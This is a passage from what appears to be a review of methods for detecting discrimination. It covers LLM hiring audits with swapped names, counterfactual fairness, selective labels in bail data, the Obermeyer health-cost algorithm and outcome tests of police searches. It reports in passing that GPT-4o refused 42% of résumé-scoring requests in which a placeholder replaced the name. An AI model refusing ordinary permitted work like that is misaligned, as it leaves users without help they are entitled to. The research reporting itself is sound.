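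Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the design of Kline and colleagues as closely as they could. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same age, sex, education and work history, and differed only in whether their names were distinctively black or white. They instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

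Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, each judged 24,024 such pairs. Thirteen also judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured black or female names. Gaps in brackets are too small to distinguish from chance.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
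|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
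| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names and men. Nine of the other thirteen favoured black names, although the small gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the other twelve models in the gender test favoured women.

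To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. If b pairs favour the white name and c pairs favour the black name, the test statistic is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the black name in 443, which gives a value of 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 871 and 904, which give a value of 0.6.

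GPT-5.4-mini, whose average gap was close to zero, therefore gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. A model can be affected by names even when its average gap is near zero. Some of these differences are probably random, since language models can answer the same request differently even on settings meant to prevent it.

In percentage points, the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo almost equals the human one. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger, but they put the human gap at 1.6 points, while Kline and colleagues report 2.1. But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, so its gap means it rejected black names about a quarter more often than white ones. The human employers rejected most people, so their rejection rates for the two groups differed by only about 3%.

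The models and human employers also had different information. The prompt gave the company, job title, location and date of each posting, but apparently not the duties or requirements. The models may have relied more on names than they would have with a full job description. GPT-oss-120b's rate of yes answers was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is far larger than any of the gaps between groups.

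Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced prejudice from its training text, and that developers later overcorrected before moving towards neutrality. The OpenAI models' results fit this account, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to about zero. But the study included only one model from 2023 and did not test how training affected any model's results.

They also report that models favouring black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common cause. That pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the other twelve models, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is roughly zero.

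### Japan, India and earlier tests

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in Japanese. The researchers converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, a difference that would matter mainly for those close to a cut-off.

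According to the abstract, all five models showed the preference, but the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was not statistically significant without extra instructions. That model did favour women in the American test. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a clear preference for women in the Japanese test but none in the American one. A gap measured in one setting may therefore not appear in another, even for the same model.

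Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not significantly reduce the gap. Removing the name nearly eliminated it, because the male and female versions of each request were then identical. Identical requests still received different scores 17% of the time. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

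*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested for caste bias in India by comparing surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, with other surnames. Four models showed no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, although earlier correspondence tests had documented discrimination by Indian private employers.

Some individual scores differed sharply between names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same weakened résumé for a surgeon 30 points under the name Rahul Damor, whose surname is from the protected group, and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. In other examples, the name from the protected group scored higher. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, so the differences may reflect the models' general unreliability more than caste.

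The same four models also scored résumés with 400 first names associated with white, black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Roy and colleagues found 29 significant differences between groups, all in one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra. It gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

Results from earlier tests vary more for race than for gender. In 2023 Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or gender in a small number of models. In 2024 Bloomberg reported racial bias in GPT's résumé rankings, and An and colleagues (2025) found that several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to black men's names. The advantage for women has appeared more often. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study by Rozado that found it in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions.

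One 2025 study of caste bias found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another, which used interview transcripts, found no significant effect. The studies used different models and names. Forcing a choice or changing the order of candidates can also change a model's answers.

### Counterfactual fairness

A name test asks what would happen if the same file carried a different name. One could also ask what would have happened if the person had belonged to a different group. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues turned this second question into a criterion called counterfactual fairness. For a person in group A with recorded facts x, it requires:

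$$P(D_{G\leftarrow A}=1 \mid X=x, G=A) = P(D_{G\leftarrow B}=1 \mid X=x, G=A)$$

Here D with the subscript G←B is the decision the person would have received as a member of group B. To calculate it, one changes the person's group in a causal model, lets everything that group membership affects change too, and keeps everything else the same.

Suppose a hiring tool gives ten points for each year of work experience and has no information about sex. Suppose also that every woman who applies has lost two years of paid work to family care, which she would not have lost as a man. A woman with six years of experience scores 60. If a researcher puts a man's name on her file, the score is still 60, so the tool passes the name test. But as a man she would have had eight years of experience and scored 80, so the tool is not counterfactually fair.

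Deleting the group label does not solve this problem, because sex still affects the score through experience. In this case it even prevents a solution. The tool would have to credit women with two more years of experience to satisfy the criterion, and it can't do that without knowing who is a woman.

A fact with no bearing on the job can also affect the score because it reveals a person's group. Such a fact is called a proxy. Suppose managers used to rate women ten points lower than men who did equally good work. Women make up 90% of the people who mention netball on their résumés and 40% of the rest. The average unfair deduction is then nine points for people who mention netball and four for the others. A tool that learns to predict the ratings without knowing anyone's sex will take five points off for mentioning netball.

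In 2018, Reuters reported that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Changing only the first name might not have revealed the problem. The bank described earlier that judged applicants by neighbourhood would pass a name test. Removing names does not remove proxies either. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite evidence that hobbies and languages can still bias a model's judgment of an anonymous résumé.

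Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe matched résumés as a direct way to carry out Kusner's thought experiment. This is true only if group membership has not affected anything else on the résumé. In the experience example, a matched pair holds experience constant, but a test of counterfactual fairness would change it along with group membership.

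In their own method, language models write résumés for both qualified and unqualified candidates, so an auditor can check whether a sign of group membership wrongly promotes people or wrongly holds them back. But most of the variants change several things at once. One gives the candidate a North African woman's name, a long commute, knowledge of Arabic and a disability, so a lower score could be due to any of them.

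The method also ranks each variant only against other résumés with the same variant. If the tool took ten points off every résumé with one variant, their order would not change, and only comparing scores across variants would reveal the penalty.

Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that people may dispute, because nobody can observe the record a woman would have had as a man. In the form given here, the criterion also rules out every effect of group membership on the decision, including effects an employer could defend. If experience makes people better at the job, crediting women with two extra years of experience may fairly compensate for unequal family duties, but it makes the score a worse guide to their present skill. This is the same disagreement as the one over unfair wages in Colby.

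### Does a name signal only race or sex?

A name can suggest more than race or sex. If employers assume that Lakisha grew up poor, a test might measure class prejudice. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records, which show how many of the mothers who chose each name had finished high school. If class explained the gap, names chosen by more educated mothers should have done better within each race.

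Black names associated with less educated mothers did not consistently receive fewer callbacks. For example, 74% of the mothers of babies named Jamal had finished high school, compared with 53% for Leroy, but Leroy received more callbacks (9.4% against 6.6%). A better address also did not help applicants with black names more than those with white names.

The check on names is weak because each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés and each female name on about 200. Kline and colleagues used a much larger sample and about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. They found no detectable differences between first names of the same race and sex.

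Neither result rules out the possibility that employers assume everyone with a distinctively black name is poor, since applicants with those names would then all do equally badly. But those employers would still be rejecting people because of a sign of their race. The objection is stronger against the idea that the gap applies to all black applicants, since many have names that do not reveal their race.

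Names go in and out of fashion, so they can also suggest age. Kline and colleagues reduced this problem by stating the candidate's age or graduation year, as did Gao and colleagues. Other differences are easier to miss. Japanese women's names tend to be shorter than men's, so Hoffstedde and colleagues adjusted for length. They also matched the names by popularity.

### Unequal variation in unseen qualities

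Identical résumés can still lead to different expectations about what they leave out. In *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998), the economist James Heckman makes this point about audits, including those that send matched actors to job interviews. He argues that such tests can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists. The same can happen with written applications.

Suppose employers want people whose total ability is above a bar c. The résumé shows part of that ability, q. Employers believe that the unseen part, such as reliability, is equal on average in two groups but varies more in group B. If they call back applicants as often as they expect them to clear the bar, then:

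$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the unseen part and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With σ at 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, the callback rates are:

| Résumé | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One point below the bar | 16% | 25% |
| One point above the bar | 84% | 75% |

Employers hold both groups to the same standard and expect the same average ability, but a test with weak résumés would suggest bias against A, and a test with strong résumés would suggest bias against B.

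*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) proposes solving this by varying the quality of the résumés. On the bell curve, the rates for group A correspond to −1 and +1, and those for group B to −0.67 and +0.67. The better résumé moves group A 1.5 times as far, which gives the ratio of the two standard deviations. Multiplying group B's values by 1.5 gives −1 and +1, so the apparent bias disappears.

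The correction works only if employers value the qualifications equally in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés helped black applicants less. If that was because employers thought black applicants varied more, the experiment probably understated the bias, since greater variation should have helped them when callback rates were as low as 10%. But Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may have stopped reading when they saw a black name. In that case, the smaller benefit would not reflect a belief about variation, and the correction would be wrong.

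Heckman's objection matters a great deal for explaining a gap or predicting it for other applicants, but less for determining whether the name changed the decision. An employer who treats identical résumés differently because of beliefs about a group is still treating people differently by group. Kline and colleagues note that this is illegal in US hiring whatever the motive.

Heckman also pointed out that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, while applicants may be able to avoid the firms that discriminate most. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, which makes avoiding it more plausible, provided applicants know which companies those are.

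### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

A deeper objection follows from Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's view that traits such as sex consist partly of social patterns. A causal model treats education, work and family duties as separate from sex and influenced by it. If some of these patterns are part of sex itself, one cannot change a person's sex while holding them fixed.

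A black applicant's résumé might say that she attended a historically black college and led its gospel choir. If a researcher changes only the name to one that suggests a white applicant, the résumé describes an unusual white applicant, and an employer may react to the oddity. If the researcher also changes the college and the choir, the two résumés no longer show the same education and experience. Someone has to decide which details belong to race and which count as qualifications, and that is partly a moral judgment.

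Defenders of correspondence tests can reply that the tests change only the name on a résumé, not anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that they assigned names, and their finding that employers respond to those names holds whatever race ultimately is. This reply does not work for counterfactual fairness, which depends on what the decision would have been for the same person in a different group.

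Changing only the name or group also limits what a finding of no gap can prove. A tool that gives the same score to otherwise identical résumés may still reward experiences that one group has had far less chance to gain.

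## Missing and mismeasured outcomes

Error rates and calibration depend on records of what happened later, which are often incomplete or measure something other than the outcome people care about. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that studies of the predictive accuracy of court risk tools often pay too little attention to how the recorded outcomes came about.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

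Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a tool.

An error rate calculated on released defendants describes only the people judges chose to release, and judges may choose differently in different groups. In this invented example, each group has 500 defendants who would not offend if released:

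| Defendants who would not offend | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 350 |
| **True false positive rate** | **40%** | **30%** |
| Flagged but released | 50 | 120 |
| Not flagged and released | 200 | 280 |
| **False positive rate among released defendants** | **20%** | **30%** |

In group B, the judges ignore the flag and detain a fifth of both flagged and unflagged people, so the released defendants give the correct false positive rate. In group A, they detain three-quarters of the flagged people and a third of the others, so most of the tool's false positives are missing from the data. An auditor would report a false positive rate ten points higher for group B, when the true rate is ten points higher for group A.

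Some fairness criteria cannot be tested using data only on the people who were selected. One version of equal error rates requires that applicants who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one in each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a bank that checks this using only its borrowers will always find no gap between groups, because every borrower got a loan.

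### Filling in outcomes from similar people

One remedy is to predict each missing outcome from the known outcomes of people with similar records. This assumes that a detained defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. But judges also see things that aren't in the record. If they use this information to detain the people who seem most likely to flee, predictions based on released defendants will underestimate the risk that the detained ones would have fled.

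Valdrighi and colleagues derive how such mistakes affect a comparison between groups. If the gap is the share of group A who would repay a loan minus the share of group B, then:

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + r_A\varepsilon_A - r_B\varepsilon_B$$

Here r is the share of a group that the bank rejects, and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among the rejected people. Suppose the predictions for rejected people are ten percentage points too high in both groups, but the bank rejects 60% of group A and 20% of group B. The estimated gap is then off by 6 − 2 = 4 points because the rejection rates differ.

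Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much the treatment of missing outcomes matters, using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. The official record hides the problem, because people in jail almost always come to court. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail failed to appear. Steging and Zbiegień trained models to predict failure to appear after treating the detained defendants in five ways:

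| Treatment of detained defendants | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | They would have come to court if released |
| Count them all as failing to appear | They would not have come |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced release, and everyone had some chance of release |
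| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | Similar records mean similar behaviour |

The choice of how to treat missing outcomes sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice between three types of statistical model did. The known outcomes gave little help in choosing a treatment, because every combination of model and treatment scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on the released defendants, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Even if one combination had scored clearly higher, it might not have been the best at predicting what detained people would have done.

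### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. If the assignment is effectively random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' cases reveal some of the outcomes missing from the strict judges' cases.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 70 of 100 and 10 miss court. The lenient judge releases 20 more people, and 8 more miss court. The extra 20 people therefore have a 40% risk of missing court, even though nobody can identify them.

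This calculation also assumes that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge released. If the two judges prefer to release different kinds of defendants, the 8 extra failures don't all come from the 20 extra people. A further assumption is that the judge affects whether a defendant comes to court only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also sent reminders about court dates, the comparison would mix the effect of the reminders with the effect of release. The comparison also provides no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

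Researchers also use this kind of natural experiment to measure judges' own bias. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops related methods for measuring whether decisions become more or less accurate when judges override an algorithm.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues combined both remedies in a study of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider when setting bail. The algorithm used facts such as the current charge and criminal record, but not race.

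The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1% would miss court if released. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. This suggests that the judges underestimated the risk, but they may have recognised and accepted it.

The researchers compared judges of different leniency. Within the same courthouse, weekday and year, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to how lenient their judge was. If judges ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm does, a stricter judge would detain the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained more people than the most lenient fifth. All of these extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

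Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 more people per 100 defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only about 6 more per 100, starting with those at highest predicted risk. This calculation starts with the people the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known, and only adds detentions, so it doesn't require guessing what any detained person would have done.

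A more ambitious simulation replaced all the judges' decisions with the algorithm's ranking. This meant releasing some people whom judges had detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes from similar defendants who had been released. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear would have fallen by 24.7%. Or the courts could have jailed 41.8% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. A suitably designed ranking could have kept such gains while also reducing the share of black and Hispanic people in jail.

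These larger figures depend on the assumption that people with similar records behave similarly. The researchers found broadly similar results even when they assumed that judges' unrecorded information was very important. They also trained a model to imitate the judges using recorded facts alone, and its decisions had better results than the judges' own. If the judges' extra information had been useful overall, they should have done better than the model. The model's better results make the assumption more plausible but do not prove it, since irrelevant observations could have outweighed useful ones. The simulated courts also always follow the ranking, which real judges might not do.

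### Reporting a range

An analyst who does not want to make assumptions about detained people can calculate the lowest and highest possible base rates. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants in group A, and 140 of them miss court. The base rate is 14% if all 300 detained people would have come to court and 44% if none would have. In group B, the court releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 120 miss court, so the base rate is between 12% and 32%.

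Group A's base rate could therefore be anywhere from 18 points lower than group B's to 32 points higher, so the data alone do not show which group has the higher risk. Assuming, for example, that detained people are at least as risky as released ones would narrow the range.

Random assignment can make some comparisons exact. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) discusses the methods used in the Dane County trial, where the judge saw the tool's advice in only some cases, chosen at random. Those methods can estimate the difference between the judge's decisions with and without the advice. The two sets of cases should contain equal shares of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if the judge releases fewer of them in one set, the judge must have imposed cash bail on more of them. The methods can only give a range for the tool acting alone,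 because no set of cases shows what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions.

A wide range can still be enough to show that a tool needs replacing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) measures accuracy by the share of people a tool classifies correctly and fairness by equal selection rates. It gives a test of whether a tool could offer one of the best available trade-offs between the two for at least some possible values of the missing outcomes. If the tool could not, the paper shows how to construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in US employment cases, where an employer can lose if a less discriminatory practice would serve its needs equally well. Applications to real data are still in development.

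### When spending stands in for illness

Even a complete record can mislead if it captures the wrong outcome. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome misstates the outcome of interest by different amounts in different groups.

The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems use commercial tools to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The researchers obtained the inputs, scores and prediction target of one widely used tool, and the health records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme.

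At the score needed to qualify, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

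The tool did not use race, and it predicted medical costs, as its developer had designed it to do. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against costs would have found little wrong.

The health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Illnesses can go unrecorded if people rarely see a doctor, so the true gap in health may have been larger than the measured one.

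To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. Each predicted a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
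| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients among those the model identified. The new model was better at finding sick patients, though it was worse at finding those with high costs.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in black patients than in white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

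Doctors could also refer patients with lower scores to the programme, but their referrals corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

This comparison was possible because the hospital's records covered both spending and health. Without a second measure of this kind, a difference between groups could be real or could come from biased labels, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that the available data alone cannot settle which. An auditor may need to find another outcome to compare or run a separate study.

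### Rearrest as a stand-in for crime

Courts face a harder version of the problem because nobody has a complete record of crime. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 75% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool that is perfectly calibrated for arrests could give group A scores that are 50% higher on average, even though both groups reoffend equally often.

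*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where police were concentrated in certain areas and so arrested black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did the same.

They also show that giving a tool more information can make this problem worse. For example, if two people have each been arrested twice, but the police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, then the first person has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. The first person is probably less likely to offend again, but heavier policing may still make that person more likely to be arrested again. A tool that knows the neighbourhoods can therefore be better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

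A developer should leave a fact out of a model if, among people whose other records are alike, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Nobody can observe the link with crime directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county and simulated their later offending under different assumptions. Whether adding neighbourhood to the model helped depended on how they assumed it was related to crime.

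A more direct test used a synthetic version of the health data from Obermeyer and colleagues to compare two models trained to predict costs. One model used only current health, and the other also used past costs and demographic facts such as race. The simpler model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Removing information therefore reduced the harm from a bad target without changing the target.

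### Whether a tool inherits or reverses bias

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a tool trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it. In the paper's model, police officers search pedestrians whom they think likely enough to be carrying contraband, such as drugs. Officers search white people whose risk is at least c. Officers biased against black people use a lower threshold for them, c − τ, where τ measures the bias. A developer then trains a tool on the results of the searches.

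The officers also see behaviour that they don't record. Suppose that among white and black pedestrians with identical records, half act calmly and have a 10% chance of carrying contraband, and half act nervously and have a 50% chance. Officers search white people whose risk is at least 40%, so they search only the nervous ones. Their bar for black people is 10%, so they search all of them. What the tool learns depends on how the developer uses the data:

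| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Actually carrying contraband | 30% | 30% |
| Tool learns from searched people only | 50% | 30% |
| Tool learns to predict whether officers search | 50% | 100% |
| Tool counts people not searched as carrying nothing | 25% | 30% |

If the tool learns only from the results of searches, it predicts a higher risk for white people, because the officers searched only the riskiest white pedestrians but searched black pedestrians at every level of risk. Rambachan and Roth prove that, in this model, more bias against black people can never raise the tool's estimate of their risk, and may lower it. They call this bias reversal. It does not make the tool fair. In the example, officers who used the tool to search everyone with a predicted risk above 40% would search all of these white pedestrians and none of the black ones, although the two groups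 are equally likely to carry contraband.

The tool inherits the officers' bias if it is trained to imitate their decisions. Hiring tools are commonly trained this way. The tool also inherits the bias if the developer counts people who were not searched as carrying nothing. In bail data, treating missing outcomes as harmless has the opposite effect. If judges detain too many people from one group and the data count all of them as having come to court, the group will look safer than it is.

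Bias reversal depends on the officers having useful information that the tool lacks. Without it, searching more black people would not change the average risk of the black people searched who have a given record. The model also assumes that search results are accurate, so it does not cover officers who plant evidence. Prejudice might also have different effects if it takes the form of mistaken stereotypes instead of a lower bar for searching them.

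### When experts disagree about the right answer

In medicine, the label is often an expert's opinion, and experts disagree. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how this disagreement can change the measured benefit of an AI tool. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers had trained the tool on other images from the same public collection.

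The students' accuracy, measured against the collection's own labels, rose from 60.4% without the tool's help to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then relabeled the images and considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify as healthy or arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% without help to 80.8% with it, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main test.

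Most of the original gain came from the 23 ambiguous images, where the tool had moved students towards the collection's labels. The panel's labels are not necessarily better, since its members often disagreed about the exact grade. Students also showed no significant gain on the 27 clearer images when scored against the collection's labels, so the result changed mainly because the researchers had dropped the ambiguous ones. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the ambiguous ones as healthy, the benefit almost disappeared.

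The study did not compare demographic groups or test whether AI assistance changes experts' labels. But if annotators had used this tool to label new test images, its influence on them would probably have made it look more accurate on those images.

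## Detecting bias in human decisions

Correspondence tests work on employers because employers evaluate applicants on paper. Researchers can't send a judge a fictitious defendant or a police officer a fictitious driver, so they have to study records of real decisions. The records usually include each person's group, some facts about the case, the decision and sometimes the outcome. They never show how suspicious the officer was or how risky the judge thought the defendant was, so every method needs an assumption to make up for the missing information.

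### Adjusting for recorded facts

The plainest method compares how often people from each group get the favourable decision, after adjusting for differences in their cases. Analysts usually do this by fitting an equation such as:

$$D = \alpha W + \beta X + \text{error}$$

In a study of bail, D is 1 if the judge released the defendant, W is 1 if the defendant is white, and X stands for recorded facts such as the charge. The number α is the gap in release rates between white and black defendants with the same recorded facts.

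Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, made this comparison for 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Before trial, 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants went free, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. Comparing only cases from the same court and period reduced the gap to 6.8 points. Also adjusting for charges, criminal record and other recorded facts reduced it to 5.2 points. None of these gaps necessarily measures bias, because an analyst can make the same two mistakes here as when comparing job applicants with similar qualifications.

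One mistake in measuring bias is to leave out a relevant fact. For example, judges who treat equally risky people alike might release 85% of the defendants who would stay out of trouble and 55% of those who would not, whatever their race. If the share who would get into trouble is 9 percentage points higher among black defendants than among white defendants, the judges' release rate will be (0.85 − 0.55) × 9 = 2.7 points lower for black defendants. An analyst who cannot observe the defendants' risk may mistake this gap for discrimination.

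A small unmeasured bias can undermine a finding of discrimination. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) at first finds evidence of discrimination against minority civilians in police use of force. The result is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for an unmeasured bias of 1.06 in whom officers encounter, on a scale where 1 means no bias.

The second mistake is to adjust for a fact that is a product of bias. In this invented example, two groups of 100 defendants are equally likely to return to court if released, but police have stopped group A more often, so 60 people in A and 20 in B have an earlier arrest. A judge releases half of the people with an earlier arrest and 90% of the others. That frees 66 people in A and 82 in B, although the groups are equally risky. Among people with the same arrest history, the gap is zero, so an analyst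 who adjusts for arrests will report that the judge's decisions disadvantage neither group.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains that adjusting for too few facts can skew the comparison, and so can adjusting for many. In New York, the adjustment behind the drop from 6.8 to 5.2 points may have removed a legitimate difference between the groups or hidden part of the bias.

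### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for bias by comparing how decisions turn out for each group, instead of how often each group gets a given decision. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, those borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. If police officers search one group on weaker suspicion, by contrast, those searches should turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of other groups. An analyst can use this outcome test without knowing everything the officer saw.

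Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, applied both methods to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Driver | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% |

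Officers searched black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers, and those searches found contraband less often, so both the search rates and the success rates suggest discrimination. Officers searched Asian drivers least often, but those searches found contraband less often than searches of white drivers, so only the success rates suggest discrimination against Asian drivers.

The outcome test can fail even when officers apply one standard to everyone. Simoiu and colleagues imagine that every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell the types apart, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. Someone applying the test would wrongly conclude that officers need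 less suspicion to search a black driver. This is the infra-marginality problem again, since none of these drivers is near the 10% threshold.

The same example shows how the test can miss real discrimination or give a badly wrong estimate of its size. Officers who demanded a 70% chance before searching a white driver but only 10% for a black driver would search exactly the same people, with the same success rates. Officers who demanded 10% for white drivers and 45% for black drivers, which is a bias against white drivers, would do so too. Nobody could distinguish the three police forces by analysing these searches alone.

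### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues responded with a "threshold test", which tries to estimate the level of suspicion at which officers decide to search. It assumes that an officer judges each driver's chance of carrying contraband, R, and searches if R reaches a threshold t that may depend on the driver's race. Two observed figures then depend on t and on how R varies among the drivers stopped:

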